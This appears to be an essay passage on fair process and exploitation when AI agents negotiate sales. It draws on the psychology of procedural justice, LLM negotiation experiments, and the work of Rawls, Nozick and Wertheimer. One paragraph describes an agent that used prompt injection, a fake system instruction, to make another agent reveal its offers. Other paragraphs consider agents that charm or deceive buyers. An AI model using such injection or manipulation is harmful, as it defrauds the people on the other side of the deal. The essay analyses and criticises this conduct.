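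Consistency here applies to how the sale is conducted, not to the price. Buyers who bargain differently will pay different prices. A rule against that would be an outcome standard, or would replace bargaining with a fixed price.

Three of the four parts of the process standard concern information. They ban deception, unclear terms and unequal access to information. The fourth, time to decide, is partly about respect, because a needless deadline is a form of pressure. But an agent could meet all four parts and still insult the buyer, or give him a worse deposit rule than the last customer. The psychologists' model also includes courtesy and consistency.

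### What an opponent doesn't owe

Most of this research concerns people with authority over others. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues left out studies of how fairly co-workers or customers had treated employees. Bies and Moag themselves thought bargaining might be different. Kleshinski and colleagues quote them as suggesting that in a negotiation it may be "relatively 'fair' to bluff or 'shade the truth'".

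Some of what a judge or manager owes doesn't transfer to a negotiator. The table applies Leventhal's six rules, along with explanation and respect, to the car sale:

| Duty of a judge or manager | Does the selling agent owe it to the buyer? |
|---|---|
| Apply the same rules to everyone | Yes, in how it runs the sale |
| Set aside self-interest | No, because it works for the seller |
| Set aside prejudice | Yes |
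| Use accurate information | Yes, in what it tells the buyer, but it can keep the seller's limit secret |
| Let people correct errors | Yes, for mistakes about the car or terms, but he has no appeal against the price |
| Reflect everyone's concerns | No, though it should let him state his own |
| Follow ordinary moral standards | Yes, though people disagree about bluffing |
| Give reasons for the outcome | No, but any reason it gives must be true |
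| Show respect | Yes |

The duty to give reasons changes most in a negotiation. Employees can expect a manager to explain why they got a certain raise. If a buyer asks a seller's agent why a car costs $5,900, the full answer may be that the agent thinks he will pay it. The agent doesn't have to say so, any more than it has to reveal that the seller would take $4,000. It can decline to explain, or point to the car's low mileage if that really affected the price. But it can't say that the seller can't go lower.

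The agent doesn't have to be neutral in the way a judge does, because the buyer can refuse its price, whereas a defendant can't refuse a verdict. But being able to refuse only helps the buyer if he knows what he is being offered and is free to think about it. The duties to inform him and not to pressure him therefore matter more in a negotiation than in court, since he relies on his own judgement instead of somebody else's impartiality.

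A negotiator's duties might also depend on how the other side behaves. Kleshinski and colleagues had 199 pairs of students negotiate staff terms for a company merger or takeover, 98 pairs face to face and 101 by instant message. Afterwards, each student rated the other's respectfulness and candour. Face-to-face pairs had less personal conflict and more equal results when their ratings of each other matched, even if both ratings were low. Instant-message pairs didn't get this benefit, and they tended to rate each other as less respectful and less candid.

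AI agents usually bargain in writing, so the instant-message result is the closer comparison. Neither result justifies lying to a buyer who lied first. The students rated how honest their opponents seemed, and those ratings don't show who deceived whom. Low conflict between two people who distrust each other also doesn't make their conduct fair.

### When both negotiators are programs

The buyer may also use an AI agent. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Binkyte (2025) tested whether explanation and respect affect which offers language-model agents accept. One GPT-4 agent proposed to another how they should divide ten tokens. The second agent rated the message for respect and for explanation, each from 1 to 5, then accepted or refused the offer and gave its main reason.

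Binkyte varied four features of these exchanges:

- the tone, which was respectful or dismissive;
- the justification, which was clear ("My task requires 3 subtasks using tokens") or vague ("I just need them more");
- the split, which was 5–5, 6–4 or 7–3;
- the setting, which was a shared project or a competition.

This made 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, and she ran each one five times, for 120 exchanges.

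The division had the largest effect. The receiving agent refused almost all 7–3 offers, however good the message was. In the shared project, it accepted most equal splits however they were worded, but it accepted 6–4 only when the message was both respectful and well explained. Rudeness could also lead the agent to refuse an equal split. In one competitive exchange, the proposer offered five tokens each but said "we're doing this my way" and gave no reason. The receiving agent refused, citing the tone and the missing justification.

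Binkyte then fitted simple models, called decision trees, to predict acceptance from the split and the two ratings. In the shared project, the split accounted for 70% of the importance, respect for 30%, and explanation for almost none. In the competition, the split accounted for 67%, explanation for 33%, and respect for almost none. She concludes that respect matters more when agents cooperate and explanation matters more when they compete.

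The prompts may have produced much of this. They told the receiving agent to assess tone and justification, so both would be expected to affect its decisions. The competitive prompt in her published example also requires any gain to be "properly justified", which could explain why explanation mattered more there. The trees predicted every decision correctly, but with only 60 exchanges per setting, they could have done so by fitting noise. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could apply these standards when asked, but it is weaker evidence that agents would apply them unprompted.

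A deeper problem with her measure of explanation is that a plausible lie could score as well as the truth. In her comparison of people and language models, informational fairness rests on truthfulness and transparency for people, but on "linguistic clarity and plausibility" for agents. The receiving agent had no way to check whether the proposer's task had three parts. A seller's agent could likewise score well by giving a clear, detailed and false account of a gearbox it has been told is worn.

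Binkyte argues that fairness between agents is a matter of behaviour, so an agent is fair if it communicates as the norms of fairness require, whether or not it feels anything. This is her answer to the objection that nobody can disrespect software, and she accepts that language models have no consciousness or moral experience. She also argues that respect matters in practice, because agents may reject a useful proposal over its wording and rudeness may damage people's trust when they work alongside software.

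This is a good reason to measure how agents talk to each other, but it doesn't establish that one program owes respect to another. Any such duty is more plausibly owed to the people they represent. Suppose the buyer's agent refuses a price of $5,000 because the seller's agent was rude, and each principal misses out on a $1,000 gain. The seller's agent has failed the seller by being rude, and the buyer's agent has failed the buyer by giving tone more weight than money. The duty to inform applies to agents unchanged, since hiding the repair history from the buyer's agent harms the buyer just as much as hiding it from the buyer directly.

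### Respect without information, and the reverse

Suppose the worn gearbox will cost $1,500 to repair. The buyer's limit of $6,000 assumed that the gearbox was sound, so he would pay at most $4,500 if he knew about the wear. An agent that charms him into paying $5,900 leaves him $1,400 worse off than if he had bought nothing. Even at $5,000, which looked like an equal split, he loses $500. The real surplus is only $500, and an equal split of it would set the price at $4,250. An outcome standard also depends on honest information, because nobody can find the fair price from a limit based on a false belief.

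Courtesy doesn't reduce that loss, but it still has some value because people have good reason to want decent treatment whatever they are buying. If the repair history had been clean, the polite agent's silence might have cost the buyer nothing, but he can't know whether it was clean without seeing it. Politeness takes a program little effort, so he can learn little from it about whether the agent is hiding something.

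If a rude agent sends the repair history, the buyer can lower his offer to $4,250 or look for another car. The rudeness wrongs him and may drive him away from a good deal, but he can still use the information. But if an agent badgers him with forty messages in a night until he signs at $5,900, before he has asked a mechanic about the gearbox, he loses the same $1,400 as the buyer who never saw the record.

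Interpersonal justice therefore protects the buyer from both insult and pressure. Both protections matter in themselves, but freedom from pressure is worth more to him because it also lets him use what he has learned. If he had to choose, he should take a rude agent that sends the record and leaves him time to read it rather than a charming one that withholds it.

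## Can a process that feels fair be used to sell a lopsided deal?

Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that people mind a bad result less when the process seems fair, and a seller can use this to make a sale. A buyer should choose a rude agent that sends the repair history over a charming one that withholds it, but he may well sign with the charming one. An agent that has learned to seem fair might keep nearly all of the surplus and still leave the buyer content.

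### Looking fair and being fair

Jerald Greenberg, who ran the studies of employee theft, raised this problem in his 1990 paper *Looking Fair vs. Being Fair*. He treated fairness at work partly as impression management, meaning people's efforts to control what others think of them. A manager benefits from a reputation for fairness whether or not he deserves it. He can earn that reputation by being fair, but giving a good explanation and acting considerately may be quicker and cheaper.

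MacCoun describes a survey of 996 workers who had been fired or laid off. Whether they claimed wrongful termination was more closely related to how the employer treated them during the dismissal than to how much money they expected to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal if workers had found their treatment honest and respectful. Part of that saving would be legal costs worth avoiding, but part may be compensation that workers with good claims would never have asked for.

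Fortin and Fellenz, in *Hypocrisies of Fairness*, quote Joel Brockner telling managers in 2006 that with a fair process, companies could "spend a lot less money and still have more satisfied employees". Fortin and Fellenz object that researchers in this field define fairness as whatever employees perceive. By that definition, a company that only gets better at seeming fair has made as much progress as one that treats its staff better. They want researchers to also ask whether the treatment is fair by a standard that doesn't depend on employees' impressions.

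Giving people a say can also help sell a lopsided deal. The social psychologist Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that employers and employees have conflicting interests, so giving employees a limited say may be a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". For example, a firm that invites comments on a pay freeze may face fewer complaints without raising wages.

MacCoun, who discusses Cohen's argument, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because the wish for voice and dignity helps people with opposed interests cooperate but also lets those who control the money exploit them. One of his collaborators watched lawyers work out a settlement in front of a judge, with no clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse it because she was hoping for a proper hearing. So the judge dressed as he would for a trial, brought her into an empty courtroom and had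 her sit in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. On another occasion, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest the company's decisions.

The judge may not have wronged her. She wanted somebody in authority to hear her, and the judge did. But she may also have thought her testimony could affect the terms, which the lawyers had already agreed on.

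The experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley suggests that people make this mistake easily. Students who commented on a target that was already final rated the procedure as fairer than students with no say did. MacCoun adds that they also felt they had more control over the decision. The researchers warned that the effect would probably be stronger if the person in charge hid that the comments would change nothing. A selling agent would do this by answering every objection with "let me see what I can do" when its price was already fixed.

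Brockner and several colleagues also found some evidence of this in simulated negotiations in China and the United States. When people thought the process was fair, their satisfaction with the outcome had less influence on whether they would deal with the same partner again. The effect was larger among the Chinese participants. A seller who bargains courteously may therefore be able to take a larger share without losing the customer.

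### Judging a price without comparisons

Good treatment can change somebody's opinion of a price. According to fairness heuristic theory, people who can't judge an outcome directly rely on the process instead. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) tested this idea in *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know*.

Two experiments varied both the fairness of the procedure and what participants knew about another person's outcome. Some participants learned that the other person had done better than, as well as or worse than they had, and the rest learned nothing about his outcome. Everyone then rated how fair and satisfying their own outcome was. The procedure strongly affected the ratings of participants who didn't know the other person's outcome. It had less effect on those who did, whichever way the comparison went.

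MacCoun describes experiments by the same group of researchers in which having a voice mattered less to people who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, and less to people who learned the outcome before they learned about the procedure. In most of these experiments, the effect shrank but did not disappear. This suggests that a buyer who looks up prices before he contacts the agent is better protected than one who looks them up after a pleasant conversation, though a process that feels fair could still sway either of them.

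Most one-off bargains resemble the condition in which people knew nothing. The car buyer knows he is paying $5,900, but he doesn't know what the seller would have taken, what other people offered, or what the car would have cost him next week. Someone who buys the same thing every month learns what it usually costs, but the car buyer buys one car and sees one price. A price guide would help, but it gives a range for the model, and $5,900 could fall within that range and still give the seller 95% of the surplus. An old sofa or a private legal claim may have no guide at all. An agent that bargains with each customer in a separate conversation also keeps customers from seeing each other's prices.

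In these experiments, an authority handed out rewards, and people may be more wary of an opponent. The result about trustworthiness applies to bad reputations as well as good ones, so a buyer who distrusts every car dealer should give little weight to a dealer's manners. If he has not yet formed a firm opinion of AI agents, their manners could influence him more.

### What people noticed in Project Deal

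Anthropic's office market shows how much prices can move without the losers noticing. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and each employee's agent got $100 to spend. Anthropic then ran four copies of the market in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 powered every agent in two of them. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People actually exchanged goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't learn which one until they had completed a survey.

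Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same goods. On average, Opus agents sold items for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought them for $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price, and neither is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.030 and p = 0.015). In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Some of the price advantage might come from Opus finding better trading partners, since trades were not randomly assigned.

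Participants hardly distinguished between the two models, whose deals got nearly identical fairness ratings (4.05 and 4.06). Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and they ranked the two sets of purchases and sales without knowing which model produced which. Seventeen preferred Opus's set and 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 35% of the time (p = 0.345).

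A sample of 28 people is too small to show that they noticed nothing, since a modest preference for Opus could easily produce the same numbers. They were also ranking whole bundles, so some may have preferred Haiku's because it included something they particularly wanted.

The fairness ratings are hard to interpret because the scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). An average of 4 could mean that every deal seemed fair to both sides, or that as many deals seemed unfair to one side as to the other. If the two ends stood for the seller and the buyer, Opus's high prices as a seller and low prices as a buyer would have pushed its average in opposite directions, and the effects could have cancelled out even if people had noticed both.

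The sample was also unusual. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded small belongings with colleagues and spent money their employer had given them. They may have been more trusting, or less concerned about a few dollars, than a member of the public buying a car.

The main limitation is that the agents bargained with other agents. No participant talked with a courteous opponent and then accepted a bad price from it, so Project Deal can't show that a pleasant process persuades people. It does suggest that people can lose money to a better negotiator without feeling badly treated. It also complicates the explanation from van den Bos and colleagues, because participants saw the results of all four markets before answering the survey. The owner of the folding bike could have compared $65 with $38. Comparison prices may not help much unless somebody draws attention to them.

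The negotiating style people requested made little difference in this market. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had started by asking for about $26 more. After accounting for that, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices.

### Warm and dominant agents

Manner mattered more in a much larger experiment. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They conducted 180,098 negotiations over matters including the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

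Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance, so an agent could score high on both. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. After each negotiation, the agents rated their counterparts on a questionnaire covering fairness, the relationship, and satisfaction with the outcome and the process.

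An agent that failed to reach a deal on price claimed no value. In the contracts, which covered several issues, a failure earned it 500 points out of a possible 3,500. The results therefore depend on whether failed negotiations are included:

| Result | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | Fewer |
| Value claimed in price negotiations, including failures | More | More |
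| Points earned from contracts, failures excluded | Fewer | More |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No significant effect |

Warm agents did well mainly because their counterparts stayed and reached an agreement. When warm agents agreed on a contract, they earned fewer points from it than colder agents did. So warmth alone doesn't seem to help an agent take the surplus, and some satisfied counterparts had good reason to be satisfied.

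An agent that is both warm and dominant could leave its counterpart satisfied while taking a larger share. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two traits, so there was no sign that dominance cancelled the benefits of warmth. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one such agent, "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport above all else, then use what it had learned from listening to "get every drop of value" out of the deal. It was good at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving its counterparts satisfied. An agent instructed to be ruthless, "The Art of the Deal", claimed less because its counterparts kept walking away.

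However, a satisfied counterpart hasn't necessarily had a bad deal. The agent that earned the most points from contracts planned its strategy in advance and hid its reasoning, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction score in the competition. It was also in the 99th percentile for the total value the two sides created, so its counterparts may have done well even with a smaller share.

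Some exploitation did leave counterparts dissatisfied. The agent "Inject+Voss" used *prompt injection*, hiding commands to a model in text that it reads. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list its offers from first to last, with a promise that the answers would stay hidden. This made it one of the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked near the bottom for counterpart satisfaction.

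The satisfaction scores came from AI agents. In a separate check, such scores had a correlation of 0.576 with human ratings, so the two shared about a third of their variation. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways, so warmth may not account for the whole effect. GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than current models, which may respond differently to warmth and tricks.

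In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold. If so, an agent has more reason to be warm to buyers who could easily go elsewhere than to those who most need the deal.

### Does staged fairness work for long?

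Robert Folger, whose group named the fair process effect, also described a *frustration effect*. People who have their say but repeatedly get a bad result can end up angrier than people who never had a say. Being asked raises their hopes, and they may eventually decide that the invitation was a sham. Other people's opinions can also spoil the impression of fairness. MacCoun cites a 1979 experiment by Folger and his colleagues in which others' opinions of a result influenced how fair it seemed.

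The frustration effect should worry an employer that consults its staff every year but keeps freezing their pay. It is a weaker check on someone selling a single car, because the buyer bargains once and may never find out that he got a poor deal. A company whose agent sells thousands of cars takes a bigger risk, since its customers can compare prices online. But researchers have found the frustration effect much less often than the fair process effect, so neither companies nor their customers can count on it to expose staged fairness.

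A fair process also loses much of its influence when people have good evidence about what the result should have been. Linda Skitka and a colleague asked people to judge criminal verdicts. In an ambiguous case, the fairness of the trial affected their opinion of the verdict. When they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they considered a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. This fits the explanation from van den Bos and colleagues that people rely on the process to judge an outcome when they lack information about the outcome itself.

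Another reply is that it is often reasonable to trust a fair process. Nobody can investigate every purchase, and a seller's behavior is evidence about what he is selling. Suppose one used car in five has a hidden fault. If every agent is polite, the buyer learns nothing from politeness, and the chance of a fault stays at 20%. But suppose 90% of agents selling sound cars offer an independent inspection, compared with 10% of those selling faulty ones. Among cars that come with the offer, the chance of a fault is (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 3%. The buyer has good reason to trust the offer because an agent selling a faulty car has a reason not to make it.

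However, inspecting the gearbox doesn't show the buyer the lowest price the seller would accept. A judge follows fair procedures to reach the right verdict, so someone who trusts the procedure has some reason to trust the verdict. But a seller's agent wants a high price even when it bargains honestly. When the law students in Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler's study mostly divided a fixed sum, as in the car sale, their ratings of the process were unrelated to how much money they got. The buyer can reasonably conclude from an honest process that he is getting a sound car, but not that he is getting half of the surplus.

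### A disclosure test

One way to tell whether a process is fair or only seems fair is to ask whether the counterpart would still accept the deal after learning the typical price and how the agent chose its offers. The disclosure should make little difference if the process gave him accurate information and time to use it, but he will want to reconsider if his acceptance depended on not knowing these things.

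A car buyer needs to learn whether the deal is lopsided before he signs. MacCoun describes research in which people preferred whichever procedure would get them the best result, but once they had the result, they judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. A buyer who has already driven the car home may defend the price because the agent was kind to him.

The buyer must also be free to make another offer. His limit is $6,000, so he would rather pay $5,000 than go without the car, even after learning that the agent had invented a rival buyer to get that price. If he could only take the deal or leave it, the lie would pass the test.

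In the $5,900 sale, the result depends on what he learns:

| Typical price | How the agent chose its offers | What the buyer probably does |
|---|---|---|
| $5,900 | Opened at $6,300 and came down when he hesitated | Signs |
| $5,000, with several similar cars nearby | Opened at $6,300 and came down when he hesitated | Offers $5,000 or leaves |
| $5,900 | Asked about his week, learned that he needed a car by Monday, and held out | May reopen the bargaining |

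The first sale passes the test. The buyer pays the going rate, and he already knew the agent was trying to get a good price for the seller. The deal is still lopsided, but the test can't detect this because the disclosure doesn't include the seller's limit.

In the second sale, the agent told no lies, but the buyer was willing to pay up to $6,000 only because he didn't know he could get a similar car for $5,000. Signing would cost him about $900 more than buying elsewhere. The four-part process standard is less strict than the disclosure test and doesn't clearly forbid this sale, because it requires the agent to disclose facts about the car and the terms, but not the prices of similar cars.

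The third sale is the hardest to judge. A friendly question about the buyer's week may be ordinary conversation, but here his answer also showed the agent how badly he needed the car. Whether he would still sign knowing this probably depends on how he feels about it. Human customers might likewise stop confiding in Therapist 2.0 once they knew why it was listening.

The test would be too strict if the agent had to reveal its whole plan. Any buyer who knew that waiting would lower the price by another $200 would wait, so even an honest negotiator would fail. It should be enough for the agent to tell the buyer that it works for the seller, that it is trying to get the highest price it can, and which information from him it has used.

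An empty gesture can also pass the test. The woman in the courtroom might still have settled if the judge had told her that her testimony wouldn't change the terms, since the students in the target experiment valued commenting even when they knew it would have no effect. In that case, the hearing would have given her something she wanted without misleading her.

A company that sells many cars could run the test as an experiment by making the disclosure to a random half of its buyers just before they sign. If 88% of the informed buyers complete the purchase, compared with 90% of the others, very few sales depend on what buyers don't know. If only 50% of the informed buyers go ahead, many of the others are agreeing to deals they would reject or renegotiate if they knew more.

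## If nobody was deceived or forced, can the deal still be unfair?

If a buyer learns that $5,900 is the going rate and signs anyway, the deal passes the disclosure test. Nobody has lied to him or pressured him, but he still gets only 5% of the surplus. Some philosophers think he has no grounds for complaint, because any price that two people reach freely and honestly is fair. Others think one party can take unfair advantage of another even if both agree to the deal and gain from it.

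### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, John Rawls (1999) distinguishes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result.

In *perfect procedural justice*, there is a standard for the right result that is separate from the procedure, and the procedure is sure to reach that result. Suppose several people want to share a cake equally. If one of them cuts it and takes the last piece, he will cut equal slices, because that gets him the largest slice he can have. Rawls thinks such procedures are rare in cases of much practical interest.

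*Imperfect procedural justice* has a separate standard for the right outcome but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant only if he committed the offence. A court can follow every rule of evidence and still convict an innocent person.

*Pure procedural justice* has no standard for a fair result apart from the procedure itself. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets, which people make voluntarily, without cheating, and with an expected gain of zero. However the money ends up divided, the result is fair if the players really made those bets under fair conditions.

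Following the procedure makes the result fair only in this third case. An innocent person in prison has suffered an injustice even if the trial was flawless, but someone who loses $50 on a fair coin toss has not.

Anyone defending a process-only standard therefore has to show that haggling over a car is more like betting than like a trial. If the right price is $5,000, honest bargaining is an imperfect procedure, and a sale at $5,900 is like a wrongful conviction in which nobody misbehaved. But if the right price is whatever the parties agree on, $5,900 is as fair as $5,000.

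The comparison with gambling doesn't settle this, because a fair bet also needs fair odds. Suppose an agent bargains so well that its sales of cars like this one average $5,700. A buyer can expect to pay $700 more than the midpoint but still end up $300 better off than if he hadn't bought the car. Whether he has made a fair bet depends on whether the right comparison is with paying the midpoint or with not buying.

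Rawls adds that a pure procedure makes a result fair only when people actually carry it out. Fair bets could produce any distribution of the players' money, so if a possible bet were enough, any theft between them could be justified by a bet they never made. Similarly, an honest negotiation could end at any price from $4,000 to $6,000. An agent that gets $5,900 by inventing a rival buyer can't defend the price by saying an honest agent might have got it too.

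### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Robert Nozick defended free exchange in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), partly as a reply to Rawls. His *entitlement theory* has three principles:

- *acquisition*, which covers how someone can come to own a thing that nobody owned before;
- *transfer*, which covers how ownership can pass to someone else, as in a sale or a gift, but not through theft or fraud;
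- *rectification*, which covers how to put right violations of the other two.

People are entitled to what they got in these ways, and a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they have. To judge it, one needs to know its history. Its shape doesn't matter. Nozick contrasts this with *patterned* principles, such as equal shares or shares according to need, and he argues against them with a story about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain:

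1. Start with whatever distribution of money you think is just. Everyone is entitled to their share of it.
2. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to a home game. Fans drop the money into a separate box with his name on it.
3. Over the season a million people come to watch him, and he earns 1,000,000 × $0.25 = $250,000, far more than the average income.
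4. The new distribution no longer fits the original pattern. But the fans were entitled to their money, which includes being entitled to give it to Chamberlain, and people who stayed at home still have what they had.
5. The new distribution is therefore just as well.

Nozick concludes that no pattern can last unless the state keeps stopping people from making exchanges, or keeps taking away what others have chosen to give them.

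The same reasoning applies to the car. The seller bought it from its previous owner, the buyer earned his $5,900 and chose to spend it, and nobody used force or fraud. The seller is therefore entitled to the full price, even though it includes $1,900 of the $2,000 surplus. Capping the price at $5,200 would stop two adults from making an exchange they both wanted. But the agent that invents a rival has no such defense, because fraud is not a valid way to transfer money.

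But Chamberlain's deals, unlike the car sale, are not lopsided. A fan who would have paid a dollar to watch him, and pays 25 cents, keeps 75 cents of surplus. Chamberlain can therefore get rich through a million small deals like this one. The story shows that free exchange upsets patterns of distribution across a society, but it does not show that any terms two people agree on are fair between them.

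The fourth step is also open to dispute because it assumes that a just share of money comes with the right to transfer it on any terms, free of tax or other conditions. Someone who thinks a just distribution attaches conditions to ownership would not have granted that at the start.

Nozick also holds that a person with few options still chooses voluntarily if the people who narrowed those options had a right to act as they did. Lecture notes from NYU give his example of 26 men and 26 women who all rank possible partners in the same order. The most popular pair marry first, then the next, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says their marriage is voluntary. By the same reasoning, a buyer acts voluntarily in buying the last suitable car after other people have bought the rest.

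### From institutions to single bargains

Rawls would also hesitate to condemn the $5,900 sale on its own. He thinks it is a mistake to require each change in people's positions to be just when "considered as a single transaction viewed in isolation". He would instead judge the *basic structure*, a society's main political, economic and social institutions, so that nobody has to track how every sale changes who has what.

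But Rawls says that people's shares of income and wealth are a matter of pure procedural justice only when the basic structure is itself just. His reason, which he explained more fully in later work, is that honest deals don't keep that structure just.

Suppose a society starts with a just distribution and everybody deals fairly from then on. Over several generations, many separate deals and luck can still concentrate wealth in a few hands. Some children then get a much better education than others, and some citizens have much more political influence, so people no longer bargain under fair conditions. Rules about individual deals can't prevent this, because it results from the combined effect of millions of deals.

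Rawls calls the fairness of these surrounding conditions *background justice*. He gives institutions the job of maintaining it through taxes, inheritance law and equal opportunities in education, which leaves individuals and firms free to pursue their own aims within the rules. He compares this work to the professional basketball draft, in which the weakest teams choose new players first to keep teams evenly matched.

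For example, if a dealer's agents make 10,000 sales a year, each at $900 above the price that would split the surplus evenly, the dealer collects an extra $9 million a year. No buyer is worse off than if he hadn't bought. Under Rawls's theory, taxation would address the resulting concentration of wealth, without rules for what each agent charges.

A libertarian can answer that if no step wronged anybody, nobody has a complaint about the result. Taxing the dealer's gains would take money from somebody who did nothing wrong. Nozick also guards against an unfair starting point. His principle of rectification deals with past theft and conquest, and a limit he adapts from John Locke forbids people to claim unowned resources if doing so leaves others worse off.

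Rawls replied that people know the tax rules in advance and plan around them, so taxation needn't involve constant interference in their exchanges. That answers Nozick's point about interference, but not his claim that people fully own whatever they get in a free exchange.

In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), Rawls doesn't try to find first principles that apply equally to all subjects, so a dealer's critics can't use his rule that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged to set the price of a car. But the dealer can't cite him to show that $5,900 is fair, either, unless the surrounding society is just. If it isn't, an honest negotiation doesn't settle whether the price is fair.

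### Water in the desert

The main objection to a process-only standard comes from exploitation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines as taking unfair advantage of someone. Some exploitation harms its victims, usually through fraud or coercion, which a process standard already forbids. In *mutually beneficial exploitation*, the victim is better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one.

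The standard example is a lost hiker dying of thirst in a desert. A passer-by offers her a bottle of water for $1,000. He had nothing to do with her getting lost, he doesn't lie to her, and she is glad to pay. Most people still think he takes unfair advantage of her.

By the encyclopedia's arithmetic, the hiker gets almost all of the surplus. Suppose she values her life at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller. The surplus is then about $1 million, and at a price of $1,000 she keeps 99.9% of it. If exploitation meant taking most of the surplus, she would therefore be exploiting the seller. An equal split would require her to pay about $500,000.

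The car buyer at $5,900 is in almost the reverse position:

| | Car buyer | Hiker |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,900 | $1,000 |
| Total surplus | $2,000 | About $1,000,000 |
| Gain from the deal | $100 | About $999,000 |
| Share of the surplus | 5% | 99.9% |
| Cost of refusing | $100 | About $999,000 |

Refusing the deal would cost the car buyer only $100 but would cost the seller $1,900. If the buyer knew these figures, he could threaten to walk away and probably get a better price. The hiker can't make that threat. Her deal is troubling because she depends completely on one seller, and her huge share of the surplus measures that dependence.

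A lopsided deal is therefore different from an exploitative one. The desert case is a strong argument against the idea that any honest and voluntary price is fair, but it is a better argument for protecting people in desperate need than for splitting the surplus from a used car sale.

Even Nozick says that nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and that the owner of one water hole may not do so if all the others happen to dry up. But this restriction concerns natural resources that other people could otherwise have used. It doesn't seem to apply to a trader who carried his own bottles into the desert, since his owning them leaves the hiker no worse off.

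### Market prices and past wrongs

One explanation for why the $1,000 bottle is unfair is that it costs far more than water normally does. Locke took roughly this view in a short work of 1661, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in Dunkirk, where people were close to famine, than in Ostend, because the going rate in Dunkirk was higher. The buyers still had to be able to afford it. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100.

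Alan Wertheimer developed this idea in his 1996 book *Exploitation*. He argued that a fair price is what goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where nobody has an information advantage or faces undue pressure. Kuyumcuoğlu points out in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that this test covers only the transaction and ignores how well off the two parties are compared with each other.

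If several traders were competing to sell the hiker water, she might pay $2, so at $1,000 the seller overcharges her by $998. Whether the car sale is fair depends on the market price. If similar cars sell for $5,900 under competitive conditions, the sale is fair even though the seller gets 95% of the surplus. If they sell for $5,000, he has gained $900 unfairly. An agent that learns a buyer needs a car by Monday and then charges him more than the going rate does the same thing as the anchor seller.

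The encyclopedia classifies Wertheimer's test as a procedural account, even though the test produces a number, because the test treats unfairness as a defect in the conditions of the bargain. Like the disclosure test, it is stricter than the four-part process standard, under which the prices of similar cars don't matter.

Some philosophers doubt that fairness needs such ideal conditions. People can reasonably profit from knowing more than others, as professors do. Someone who forgets her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but that pressure doesn't make the price unfair. Distinguishing these cases from the desert case requires an account of which pressures and advantages are unjust. Kuyumcuoğlu also reports Ruth Sample's objection that the criterion is conservative. One reason to think so is that competition can drive wages very low when many people are desperate for work.

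The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation occurs when, because of some earlier injustice, one party gains more from a deal and the other gains less than they otherwise would have. His *Exploitation Takes Time* distinguishes this from robbery. A robber takes something his victim owns, whereas the victim of exploitation has no ownership right to what the exploiter gains or withholds.

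Suppose the car buyer was in no hurry to replace his old car and would have settled at $4,500. Then a thief stole it, and he agreed to pay $5,900 because he needed another one at once. On Steiner's account the seller exploits him, because the seller gets an extra $1,400 as a result of the theft, even if neither the seller nor the agent had anything to do with it. The same price wouldn't be exploitative on this account if the buyer had wrecked his old car through careless driving.

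Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who has defended sweatshops and price gouging, thinks earlier injustice is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. If a hiker gets stranded through her own poor planning and a rescuer demands everything she owns, he exploits her even though there was no earlier injustice. If an arsonist burns down somebody's house, a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild it profits from an injustice without exploiting the owner.

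Steiner's defenders could say that leaving someone in mortal danger is itself an injustice, however she got there. Or they could accept that people who cause their own difficulties aren't exploited, since otherwise people could take risks and expect others to bear some of the consequences. A compromise would allow the rescuer to charge a careless hiker more than an unlucky one, up to a limit.

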